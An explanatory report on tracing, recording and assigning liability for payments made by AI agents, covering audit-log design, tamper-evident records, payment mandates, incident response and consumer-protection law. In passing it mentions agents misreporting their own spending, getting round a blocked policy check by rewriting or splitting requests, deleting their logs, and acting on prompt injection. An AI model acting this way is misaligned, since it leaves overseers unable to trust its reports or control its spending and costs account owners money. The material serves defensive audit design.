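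When agents pass a task along a chain, the log may show only the last agent. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that passes a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service. If the log records only the second agent's call, nobody can tell who started the task or how the skill came to be involved.

Finally, an agent that can write to its own log can change it, even without trying to hide anything. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete last month's records.

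### Five agents and one key

Suppose a company uses five agents to handle invoices, refunds, subscriptions, data purchases and contractors' fees. All five use the same API key to request payments from a signing service, which controls one wallet. At 14:02, the wallet sends Dana 200 USDC for a 20 USDC invoice. The company has three sources of evidence.

| Source | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
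|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | The company's address sent 200 USDC to Dana's address, with a valid signature, in a block with a known time | Which agent asked, why, and whether anyone intended to pay 200 |
| Signing service's log | A request for 200 USDC arrived with the company's API key, and the service signed it | Which of the five agents sent it, or whether a person or thief with the key did |
| An agent's explanation | The model wrote this text when somebody asked | Whether the agent made the payment, and what caused it |

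The company can compare the time of the request with the five agents' chat histories. If only the invoice agent was running at 14:02, it probably sent the request, though someone who stole the key could also have done so. If all five were running and none of the histories contains the request, the company may never find out who sent it.

If each of the five agents had its own key, the company could see immediately from the service's log that the invoice agent's key had been used. It could then cancel that key and leave the other four agents working, whereas cancelling a shared key would stop all five.

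Researchers have tried to recover this information when the logs are missing. Nian and colleagues describe a method that subtly biases each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the right key can tell which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of the text fragments correctly. In a test that removed all the agents' identifiers, it scored only 21–24% for identifying agents. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, but competing methods scored below 5%, so the measure may be stricter than simple accuracy. Giving each agent a separate access key is cheaper and far more reliable, especially since payment requests contain little text to analyse.

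### What to record

Separate keys identify the agent but not the cause of the payment. For that, the company needs a record that links the original input to the transaction on the ledger. This is what a good record of Dana's payment might contain:

| Field | Example | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Invoice agent, with the versions of its model, instructions and tools | Which agent acted, and whether it has changed since |
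| Person it acted for | Maria Lopez, accounts department | Whether she had authority to delegate the payment |
| Triggering input | Invoice 118, received at 13:58, with a link to the stored copy | Whether the invoice was genuine and what it asked for |
| Proposed transaction | 200 USDC on Base to Dana's full address | Whether the error came before or after this point |
| Rule applied | Listed suppliers, up to 250 USDC, version 7: approved | Whether the rules at the time allowed the payment |
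| Approver | None required under version 7 | Whether somebody skipped an approval |
| Signature request | Request 5521 at 14:02, with a hash of the exact transaction | Whether the signer signed what the policy engine had approved |
| Transaction identifier | The identifier from the ledger | Which payment on the ledger this record describes |

A reviewer can find the error in a minute. The invoice was for 20 dollars and the agent proposed paying 200, so it misread the invoice or confused it with another. The 250-dollar limit was too high to catch the mistake.

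Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from all the relevant records, a reviewer can't establish whether the agent obeyed the rule, however many events the log holds. For example, without the approver field, nobody could check a rule that payments over 100 dollars need approval. An empty field is also ambiguous, because it could mean that no approval took place or that nobody recorded it. When no approval is needed, the record should therefore state "none required".

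The log should also include requests that the signer refused. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that rewrites an email after a policy check blocks it, and a person then approves the second version. A log of only the final email would omit the blocked version. Similarly, if an agent is refused 500 dollars and then makes five requests for 100, the log should show the refusal.

In a chain of agents, each record needs a link to the one before. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes records that include identifiers for the original request, the parent agent's record and the record of the tool the agent called. A reviewer can follow these back to the person who started the task, but only if every organisation in the chain keeps its records.

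Each component should write its own fields in the record. The policy engine records the rule, the signer records the signature request, and the approval system records the approver. If the agent fills in every field, the record is only as reliable as the agent's explanation.

### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

When somebody asks an agent why it paid Dana 200 dollars, the model writes a new answer based on whatever is in its context. It can't look back at the computation that produced the payment. If the session has ended, the context may contain little besides the question, but the model can still write a plausible answer. It may even take that answer from the question itself. For example, an agent asked "Why did you misread the invoice?" may apologise for misreading it even if it never received an invoice.

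Agents have already given unreliable accounts of their actions, such as Lobstar Wilde's "four dollars" and the OpenAI model's report that left out its unauthorised spending. An agent with a planted false memory could also cite an approval that never happened.

Reasoning that the model wrote before the payment is better evidence than a later explanation, because nobody had yet asked the model to justify anything. It may still omit the text that most influenced the model. *Faramesh* (2026), a proposed system for controlling agents' actions, records enough information for a reviewer to repeat each authorisation decision without seeing the agent's reasoning.

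Even an accurate explanation of an agent's action wouldn't settle who was responsible. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* notes that an agent may be able to explain an action it had no authority to take, or may have had authority but acted on manipulated information.

The agent's explanation is still useful as a lead. If the agent mentions invoice 131, someone can open that invoice and check whether it was for 200 dollars.

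### Records that the agent can't change

Nian and colleagues grade logs by how well they resist tampering. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the next, the system only allows new entries. Above that, each entry includes a hash that depends on the previous one:

hash of entry *n* = H(contents of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

If somebody changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one used in entry 41. At the highest level, the logging system also signs the entries, so an outsider can verify them without trusting whoever runs the log.

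A hash chain alone has two weaknesses. Someone who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash, and someone who deletes the most recent entries leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. Regularly copying the latest hash to a system run by someone else exposes both kinds of tampering with entries logged before the last copy. The key used to sign entries must also be out of the agent's reach, or the agent could sign false ones. These measures can't detect an entry that was wrong when the software recorded it, such as one with the wrong invoice number.

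Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed protected their records in this way. They also report tests of Aegis, a program that checks an agent's tool calls and writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were below 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so speed is not a good reason to leave records unprotected. Aegis recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of agents that led to it.

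The signer should write its record before it signs, and should not sign if the write fails. Otherwise, a full disk could leave the company with payments and no records of them.

### The Policy Decision Record

The Policy Decision Record is the format that Algithami proposed in January 2026 for proving a policy engine's decision to the signer.

The agent first writes an "intent", a structured statement of what it wants to do, such as paying exactly 20 USDC to Dana's address before noon. The policy engine checks the intent against its rules and returns a signed record that contains:

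- the identity of the policy engine and of the account that would pay
- the one signer that may accept the record
- the time of the decision and an expiry time soon after
- a hash of the intent
- the decision to approve or reject, and any stricter limits the engine has added

The agent sends the intent and the record to the signer. The signer checks the engine's signature and the expiry time, and confirms that the record names it as the recipient. It also compares hashes, as it would for an approved draft, and refuses to sign if the agent has changed the intent.

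The signer should also check whether it has already acted on the same record, since an agent could present the record twice before it expires. It should check, too, whether the final transaction carries out the intent, because the hash covers only the intent. Algithami's list of steps omits both checks.

The format is incomplete as a record for investigators because its core fields don't include the agent, the triggering input, the version of the rules or the person who approved an exception. In the example of the five agents, the record would prove that the engine had approved a payment of 200 USDC, but not which agent had requested it. A company that adopts the format should add the missing fields.

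The Policy Decision Record is still a proposal. Algithami's own roadmap puts the first production use 13 to 18 months after work begins, which means 2027 at the earliest.

### What an address reveals

An outsider who sees Dana's payment on the ledger has none of these records. The ledger shows only the company's address, which works like a pen name. If an exchange's identity check links the address to a person, every payment ever made from it can be traced to that person. Otherwise, the owner keeps the anonymity that worries Marino and Juels.

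ERC-8004 is a public registry meant to make agents easier to identify. It gives each agent a number, a link to a file that describes it, and a payment address. The payment address starts as the owner's own, and changing it requires a signature from the new address, so an entry is good evidence that the agent's owner controlled the payment address. But the registry identifies the owner only by an address and doesn't check who is behind it. Owners can also transfer entries, so a reviewer has to look up who owned the agent when it made the payment.

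*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base between late January and 13 May 2026. Most were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

The registry also collects reviews of agents, and these reviews are even less reliable. Xiong and colleagues classified 59% to 91% of reviewers as part of coordinated groups, depending on the network. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost about five cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. A third part of the standard, for independent checks of agents' work, wasn't yet running on any of the three networks.

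An entry can therefore help to connect an address with an agent, but it doesn't show who is responsible for that agent.

### Signed mandates

A merchant usually cares less about an agent's name than about whether the customer authorised the purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is designed to prove authorisation with mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may buy. In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops open standards (Nawrocki, 2026, *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

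Suppose a user wants an agent to buy a desk lamp for up to 60 dollars while she is asleep. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, she signs an "open" mandate that contains these limits and the agent's public key. She signs it on a screen run by ordinary software, because AP2 doesn't allow a language model to control that step. The agent finds a lamp for 52 dollars and signs a "closed" mandate for that exact purchase. The merchant checks the purchase against her limits, the payment companies check the payment, and both return signed receipts. If she is awake, she can approve the exact purchase herself.

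In a dispute, the mandates and receipts show what the user allowed, what the agent chose and what the merchant accepted, but not why the agent made that choice. AP2 also lets a trusted agent provider sign in place of the user, and the evidence then depends on how reliable the provider's own records are. AP2 defers rules on how long to keep the documents and how one agent can pass a mandate to another, so it doesn't yet solve the problem of chains of agents.

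A signed instruction can still be vague. American Express plans to protect customers from some agent errors, but ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers* (2026) notes that claims may fail if the customer asked for something subjective, such as the "best" item.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

Several card companies are developing their own versions of mandates. American Express published a framework called Intent Intelligence in October, but ABC Money reports that it had no live integrations. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, has drafted a framework that would let the companies involved in a payment see what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

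Mastercard has already tested ways to record payments made by AI agents. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live purchase of coffee that produced a record of what the customer had authorised. In a separate pilot in Singapore, a business gave an agent its own credentials and spending limits, and each transaction left an auditable record.

NIST is at an earlier stage. A draft paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asks how agents can keep tamper-proof logs and how to link their actions to a person's authorisation. It lists existing standards that might help, including OAuth, which MCP already uses and which lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password. Biometric Update reports that NIST received about 650 responses, and that more of them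 favoured adapting existing standards than inventing new ones. In November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) still described the demonstration project as planned.

| Method | What it can show | Status at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials for each agent | Which agent made a request | In use, with ordinary login systems |
| Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines | Which business an agent buys for, and its limits | Introduced in June, with a completed pilot |
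| ERC-8004 identity and review registries | Which registered agent uses an address | Live since January |
| ERC-8004 validation registry | Independent checks of an agent's work | Not live in May, when Xiong and colleagues looked |
| AP2 mandates | What a user authorised and what the agent bought | Version 0.2 published, in early pilots |
| American Express Intent Intelligence | What a cardholder authorised | Published, with no live integrations in October |
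| EMVCo framework | What a cardholder authorised | Draft, open for comment |
| Policy Decision Record | That a policy engine approved an intent | Research proposal |
| NIST guidance | How to apply identity standards to agents | Planned |

The entry for AP2 relies on Lumar, a website analysis company. As of 28 July, Lumar had found no verified production use of AP2 by an outside company, though that may have changed since.

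An owner can give each agent its own credentials without waiting for any of these standards. If each agent also has its own wallet, its payments can be distinguished on the ledger. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends also keeping an entry for each agent that lists who is responsible for it, which model and tools it uses, what it may spend and who can switch it off.

### Secrets and personal data in the log

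A log that contains more can do more damage if it leaks. A complete copy of an agent's context may include a private key. Dana's invoice may include her home address and bank details, and a refund request may mention a customer's illness. Separate wallets also reduce privacy, because a supplier who knows the data-purchasing agent's address can see what the agent pays the supplier's competitors.

Most of the fields in the record above are safe to keep. The triggering input is harder to handle because a reviewer needs to see it, but it can contain almost anything. A sensible compromise is to store the original separately, with tight access and a deletion date, and put only its hash in the main log. In a dispute, a reviewer can use the hash to check whether the stored copy is the one the agent received.

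A plain hash doesn't hide predictable text. Anyone with a list of the company's suppliers could hash every name on it and look for matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the number is kept only with the restricted copy. AP2 similarly requires merchants to use a type of signature that includes randomness, so that nobody can identify a purchase by hashing likely ones.

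Keeping the original outside the log also lets the company delete it. Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, but the company can delete Dana's invoice and leave its hash in place. After that, nobody can check what the agent read, so the company should keep the invoice for as long as someone might dispute the payment. Personal data should never go on a public blockchain, because the company can't delete it there.

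Software should remove keys and passwords before it writes an entry, because a key written to a tamper-proof log cannot be deleted later. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* allows software to redact fields that policy forbids in plain text. The log entry for the signature request needs only the hash of the transaction, not the signed transaction.

Algithami suggests that a policy engine could attach a zero-knowledge proof showing that a payment followed the rules without revealing the rules or the payment's details. This still needs research, and an investigator would need the details anyway.

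### Reconstructing one payment

A reviewer who did not build the system can test all of this by choosing one past payment and trying to explain it without asking the agent.

1. Pick a payment at random from the blockchain. Picking from the log would never turn up a payment that the log missed.
2. Use the transaction identifier to find the record, and from it the agent and the person it acted for. Ask that person whether they expected the payment.
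3. Open the stored input, check its hash, and compare the recipient and amount with the proposed transaction.
4. Apply the version of the rules that was in force at the time, and see whether it gives the same decision.
5. If somebody approved the payment, confirm this in the approval system's own history.
6. Check that the recipient, token and amount on the ledger match the approved transaction.

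If any step depends on somebody's memory, the record is missing a field. The reviewer should note how long the exercise took, since an answer that takes two days comes too late to stop an agent that is still spending. It is also worth repeating the exercise for a request the signer refused and for a payment that passed through several agents.

Reconstructing one payment successfully is weak evidence that the others can be traced. Even if a reviewer reconstructs 30 randomly chosen payments without a failure, as many as 10% of the rest could be untraceable, by the same 3/*n* rule that applies to test payments. As a last check, an administrator can change one entry in a copy of the log, and the reviewer can see whether the verification software detects the change.

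## Responding to a loss, and who pays for it

An owner who discovers a wrong payment should prevent another before working out who bears the loss, because a thief can empty a wallet or sell stolen tokens in minutes.

### Seven steps, in order

1. Withdraw the agent's permission at the signer, using a login the agent doesn't have. Asking the agent to stop is unreliable, because the request joins a context that may still contain the text that caused the payments. It also doesn't reach other sessions or a tool call that is already running.
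2. Cancel what the agent has already signed. A pending Ethereum transaction needs a replacement with the same nonce. The USDC contract also lets the owner cancel an authorisation that nobody has used yet.
3. Move the remaining money to a new key, created on a device the agent has never used.
4. Withdraw token allowances, including any that other wallets have granted to the agent's address.
5. Revoke the API keys and logins the agent could read, since they may have leaked together.
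6. Contact exchanges and stablecoin issuers with the transaction identifier and the recipient's address. An exchange may hold a deposit while it investigates, and an issuer can freeze its tokens, but only until the thief moves on.
7. Copy the agent's conversation, the signer's log and the current settings before anyone restarts or reinstalls anything.

If two people are available, one of them should start on the last two steps immediately. For card and bank payments, ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* recommends keeping a record of the instructions, spending limits and approvals, and telling the bank accurately what the customer authorised and what the agent did.

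### A leaked key or a runaway loop

Blocking the agent at the signer won't stop a thief who has copied the key. The owner has to move the money before the thief does, and must keep their own access to the signer to do it.

Suppose the leaked key controls the 200-dollar wallet, and the main wallet has granted that address an allowance of 1,000 USDC. The owner should cancel the allowance first, because that protects five times as much money and needs only the main wallet's key, which is safe. The owner should then move the 200 dollars out, paying a high enough fee to get the transfer into the next block. Thieves often run programs that take any ether as soon as it arrives at a compromised address, so if the wallet holds tokens but no ether, the owner may be unable to pay the fee. Rescue specialists can submit the ether deposit and the rescue transfer together, directly to the companies that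 assemble blocks, which leaves the thief's program no time to act.

A runaway loop doesn't give anyone else the key, so the remaining money is safe once the signer rejects the agent's requests, and the owner doesn't need a new wallet. The owner still has to cancel outstanding authorisations, stop the model charges at the provider, save the records and ask the sellers for refunds.

The owner can tell the two apart by comparing the ledger with the signer's log. If the ledger shows a transaction that the signer never signed, somebody else has the key. If the log is missing or unclear, it is safer to assume a leak, because moving the funds unnecessarily takes only some work and a small fee, while a delay could lose the whole balance.

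### What recovery depends on

Recovery depends mostly on who received the money and how quickly somebody reaches them. In September 2023, a software bug caused the stablecoin issuer Paxos to pay a fee of almost 20 bitcoin (about $500,000) to transfer about $2,000. The fee went to F2Pool, a well-known bitcoin mining group, which returned it within about a week. The bug was in ordinary software, but an AI agent could make the same mistake.

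Lobstar Wilde's tokens, by contrast, went to a stranger who quickly sold them, and public accounts of the incident describe no recovery.

Some people also contact victims and offer to recover stolen cryptocurrency if the victim first pays a fee or shares the wallet's seed phrase. These offers are almost always scams.

### US rules for bank transfers and debit cards

Suppose a user gives an agent her debit card and asks it to buy one desk lamp for up to 60 dollars. The agent buys six at 52 dollars each, for a total of 312 dollars. She authorised the agent to use her card, but she did not authorise this payment.

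Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers consumers' bank transfers and debit cards. Under the regulation, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, which the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines as a card, code or other means of access to the account.

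The regulation's official commentary applies this exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave them, and makes the consumer fully liable. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, reads the rule the same way for AI agents. It concludes that the law presumes a transfer is authorised if the consumer supplied the credentials, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. On that reading, the user pays for all six lamps unless the shop takes some back.

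She could object that software isn't a "person", so the exclusion doesn't apply. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a person other than the consumer initiate it. If the agent is only her tool, a court could decide that she initiated the transfer herself.

The exclusion ends when the consumer tells the bank that the agent's transfers are no longer authorised. Someone whose agent is misbehaving should therefore notify the bank as well as disconnect the agent, and keep proof of when they notified the bank.

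The case is different when a thief steals the login from the agent's files, because the customer never gave the thief access. If she reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, she normally owes at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500, and there may be no limit for unauthorized transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first one. The bank can't charge her even these amounts unless it has given her a summary of her liability, the contact details for reporting a problem, and its business days, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*.

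Prompt injection falls between these cases. The customer gave the agent access, but a stranger chose the payment. The customer can argue that the stranger initiated the payment without authority, and the bank can argue that the agent initiated it using access the customer had supplied.

Some bankers worry that the rules will favour customers instead. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026), from another law firm, warns that banks may unknowingly take on liability for agents' mistakes, because Regulation E also requires them to correct "incorrect" transfers. The paper's example is an agent that buys 260 chicken nuggets. But if the bank sent exactly the amount the agent told it to send, it is hard to see what the bank did incorrectly.

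### US rules for credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and many card agreements reduce it to zero. Foster explains in *Credit card holders owe no more than $50 for unauthorized charges* that the issuer also has the burden of proving that the use was authorised.

The credit card rules define authority more broadly than Regulation E does, as actual, implied or apparent. An agent has apparent authority when the cardholder's conduct makes the agent seem entitled to act. Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. The CFPB leaves the question to state or other applicable law, so the answer may vary.

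Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The CFPB's examples include the wrong quantity, late delivery and delivery to the wrong place, but the rule doesn't cover disputes about quality. This would help if the agent ordered one lamp and the shop sent six, but not if the agent ordered six, because the shop would have delivered as agreed.

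The customer must get a written dispute to the issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, and at most 90 days, to resolve it, according to Foster's *Card issuers must resolve a billing-error dispute within two billing cycles*. The customer doesn't have to pay the disputed amount in the meantime.

Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protections "murky" in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, an analysis from the personal finance company NerdWallet. That description is fair for credit cards and hijacked agents, but the text of Regulation E is fairly clear in favouring the bank when a customer willingly gave an agent a debit card.

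Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, and business credit cards have only some of the protections that consumer cards have. When the owner of a crypto wallet holds its key, there is no bank to refund a loss.

### The EU and the UK

Neither the EU's second Payment Services Directive nor the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 mentions AI agents. Both treat a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it in a form agreed with the bank. The bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, although it can usually deduct up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK if the customer lost the card or login. A customer who was grossly negligent with the login can lose the whole amount.

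Under these laws, a record that somebody used the customer's card or login doesn't necessarily prove that she consented. That may help a customer whose agent went beyond her instructions. But the bank can reply that she consented in advance or was negligent in sharing her password, and no general rule decides between these arguments.

*I'm a consumer rights expert*, from the UK consumer group Which?, reports that fully autonomous shopping agents aren't readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. It also reports that the UK competition authority holds retailers responsible for the agents they run. This doesn't cover an agent that the customer brings.

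The payment method an agent picks can change its user's rights. In *When AI spends our money, who pays*, the barrister Dunham imagines an agent that books a £2,000 holiday using a method with weaker protection, after which the holiday company collapses. If the agent had paid with a UK credit card, the user could normally have claimed from the card company, which shares liability with the seller for items that cost between £100 and £30,000. A user can avoid this problem by telling the agent which card to use and removing the other options.

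### Contracts that programs make by mistake

If the bank won't refund a purchase, the user may be able to cancel the contract with the seller, but not just because an agent made it. Almost every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999 that allows programs to form a binding contract even if no person knew about or reviewed it.

The UETA lets an individual cancel a transaction that resulted from an error they made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, follow the seller's reasonable instructions for returning or destroying what they received, and not have benefited from it. A shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no confirmation page could use this rule. The user with six lamps probably couldn't, because her own agent made the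 error. The UETA leaves such cases to the ordinary law of mistake.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) sets out when a party can cancel a contract because of its own mistake. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and materially harm the party who made it, and that party must not bear the risk of the mistake. The other party must also have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. If an agent agrees to pay 20,000 dollars for a logo that Dana advertised for 20 dollars, Dana has reason to know that something is wrong, but a shop that receives a mistaken order for six lamps does not. Even in Dana's case, a court might decide that the agent's owner accepted the risk by letting an error-prone program make contracts.

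A duplicate payment is simpler. If the agent pays invoice 118 twice, no contract entitles Dana to the second 20 dollars, and the owner can usually claim it back as money paid by mistake. To do that, the owner has to know who received it.

### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on mistaken trades between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98% of the orders that kept its market supplied with prices. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these orders, so the program stopped getting outside prices and the list of available orders gradually emptied.

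Six days later, the exchange's software wrongly calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. Almost the only offers left came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 received 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

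B2C2 won the contract claim by four judges to one. Quoine's terms described completed orders as irreversible. Another page on its website said Quoine could cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held this wasn't part of the contract.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the two customers had been mistaken about the price. The majority replied that both programs had worked as designed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange wouldn't fail, but that was not a mistake about the terms of the trades.

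Even if it had been, Quoine needed to show that B2C2 knew or should have known about it. No one at B2C2 knew of the trades as they happened. The majority reasoned that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer set it to do. It therefore examined the programmer's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The test was whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he intended to exploit that. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to keep the program running and protect B2C2 in unusual conditions, and the majority agreed.

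Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades because he thought any human would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2's own message the next morning had the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance's approach is fairer when a price is absurd, but the majority's gives traders more certainty that a completed deal will stand.

The decision doesn't bind courts outside Singapore, and the majority's reasoning is hard to apply to a language model. A model can respond differently to the same input, and nobody chooses its prices in advance. A court could look to the developer, who has never heard of the trade, or to the owner, who wrote only a general instruction. But the majority also said that the knowledge of the person running the program counts, so an owner who notices that an agent is profiting from someone's obvious error and lets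 it continue is taking a legal risk.

### What current terms say

Most companies' terms make the customer responsible for the loss. The entries below come from Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) and The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

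| Company | Who bears the loss from an agent's error |
|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer, for every trade a connected agent makes |
| Public | The customer, who must check the instructions before switching the agent on |
| Coinbase for Agents | The customer, who takes full responsibility for trading |
| Citi | The customer, if they authorised the agent to use the account |
| Target | The customer, because Target treats an agent's purchase as authorised |
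| American Express | American Express, for mistaken purchases by agents registered with it |

American Express limits its promise to "eligible customers", according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* US brokerage insurance replaces assets missing from a failed brokerage but doesn't cover losses from an unwanted trade, according to Finder.

Black Enterprise points out that federal protections may still apply despite these terms. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act invalidates any agreement that waives a consumer's rights under it, so Citi can't use its terms to charge a customer for a thief's transfers beyond the legal limits. Citi can rely on the terms more safely when the customer gave the agent her password.

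### Who should bear the loss

The user chooses the agent, writes the instructions and decides how much money it can reach. A user who bears the loss has a reason to keep the wallet's balance small and set limits. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* compares an agent to a person who borrows a credit card and buys the wrong thing, a mistake that isn't the bank's fault. But the user can't inspect the model or measure its error rate. Dunham argues that buying through an AI should never leave someone with fewer rights than buying directly.

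The developer can fix faults and spread their cost across many customers. However, it can be hard to show whether the model or the prompt caused the loss. CBS News describes an entrepreneur who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at Davos and ended up with one that cost $30,000, which he couldn't afford. The founder of the company that made the agent said such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. Developers of free software such as OpenClaw may also have no income to pay for losses. The EU's new product liability law, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product but doesn't cover purely financial losses.

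A wallet provider that runs the signer can block a payment. If it promised a limit of $40 a day and a bug let $400 through, it should clearly pay the difference. It has a much weaker duty to detect a wrong payment within the limit, because such a payment looks the same as a correct one.

Payment firms can absorb losses most easily, and making them pay would encourage them to build better checks. But PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised. Customers might also become careless, or falsely blame an agent for purchases they regret. Signed mandates would help show what the customer authorised. However, Luitel (2026) stresses in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* that a record of a disputed purchase doesn't determine who pays for it.

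The best general rule is probably that users bear losses within limits they knowingly set, and a company pays when a control it promised fails. This gives users a reason to set low limits and companies a reason to enforce them. It works badly for people who never understood the limit, so consumers also need a minimum level of legal protection.

Insurance could cover some of the remaining losses. *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a proposed Agentic Risk Standard that combines escrow with insurance. If one $20 payment in 1,000 is permanently lost, the expected loss is 2 cents per payment, but at one in 100 it is 20 cents. An insurer would need to know which rate is closer to the truth, but nobody has yet published reliable figures on how often agents lose money.
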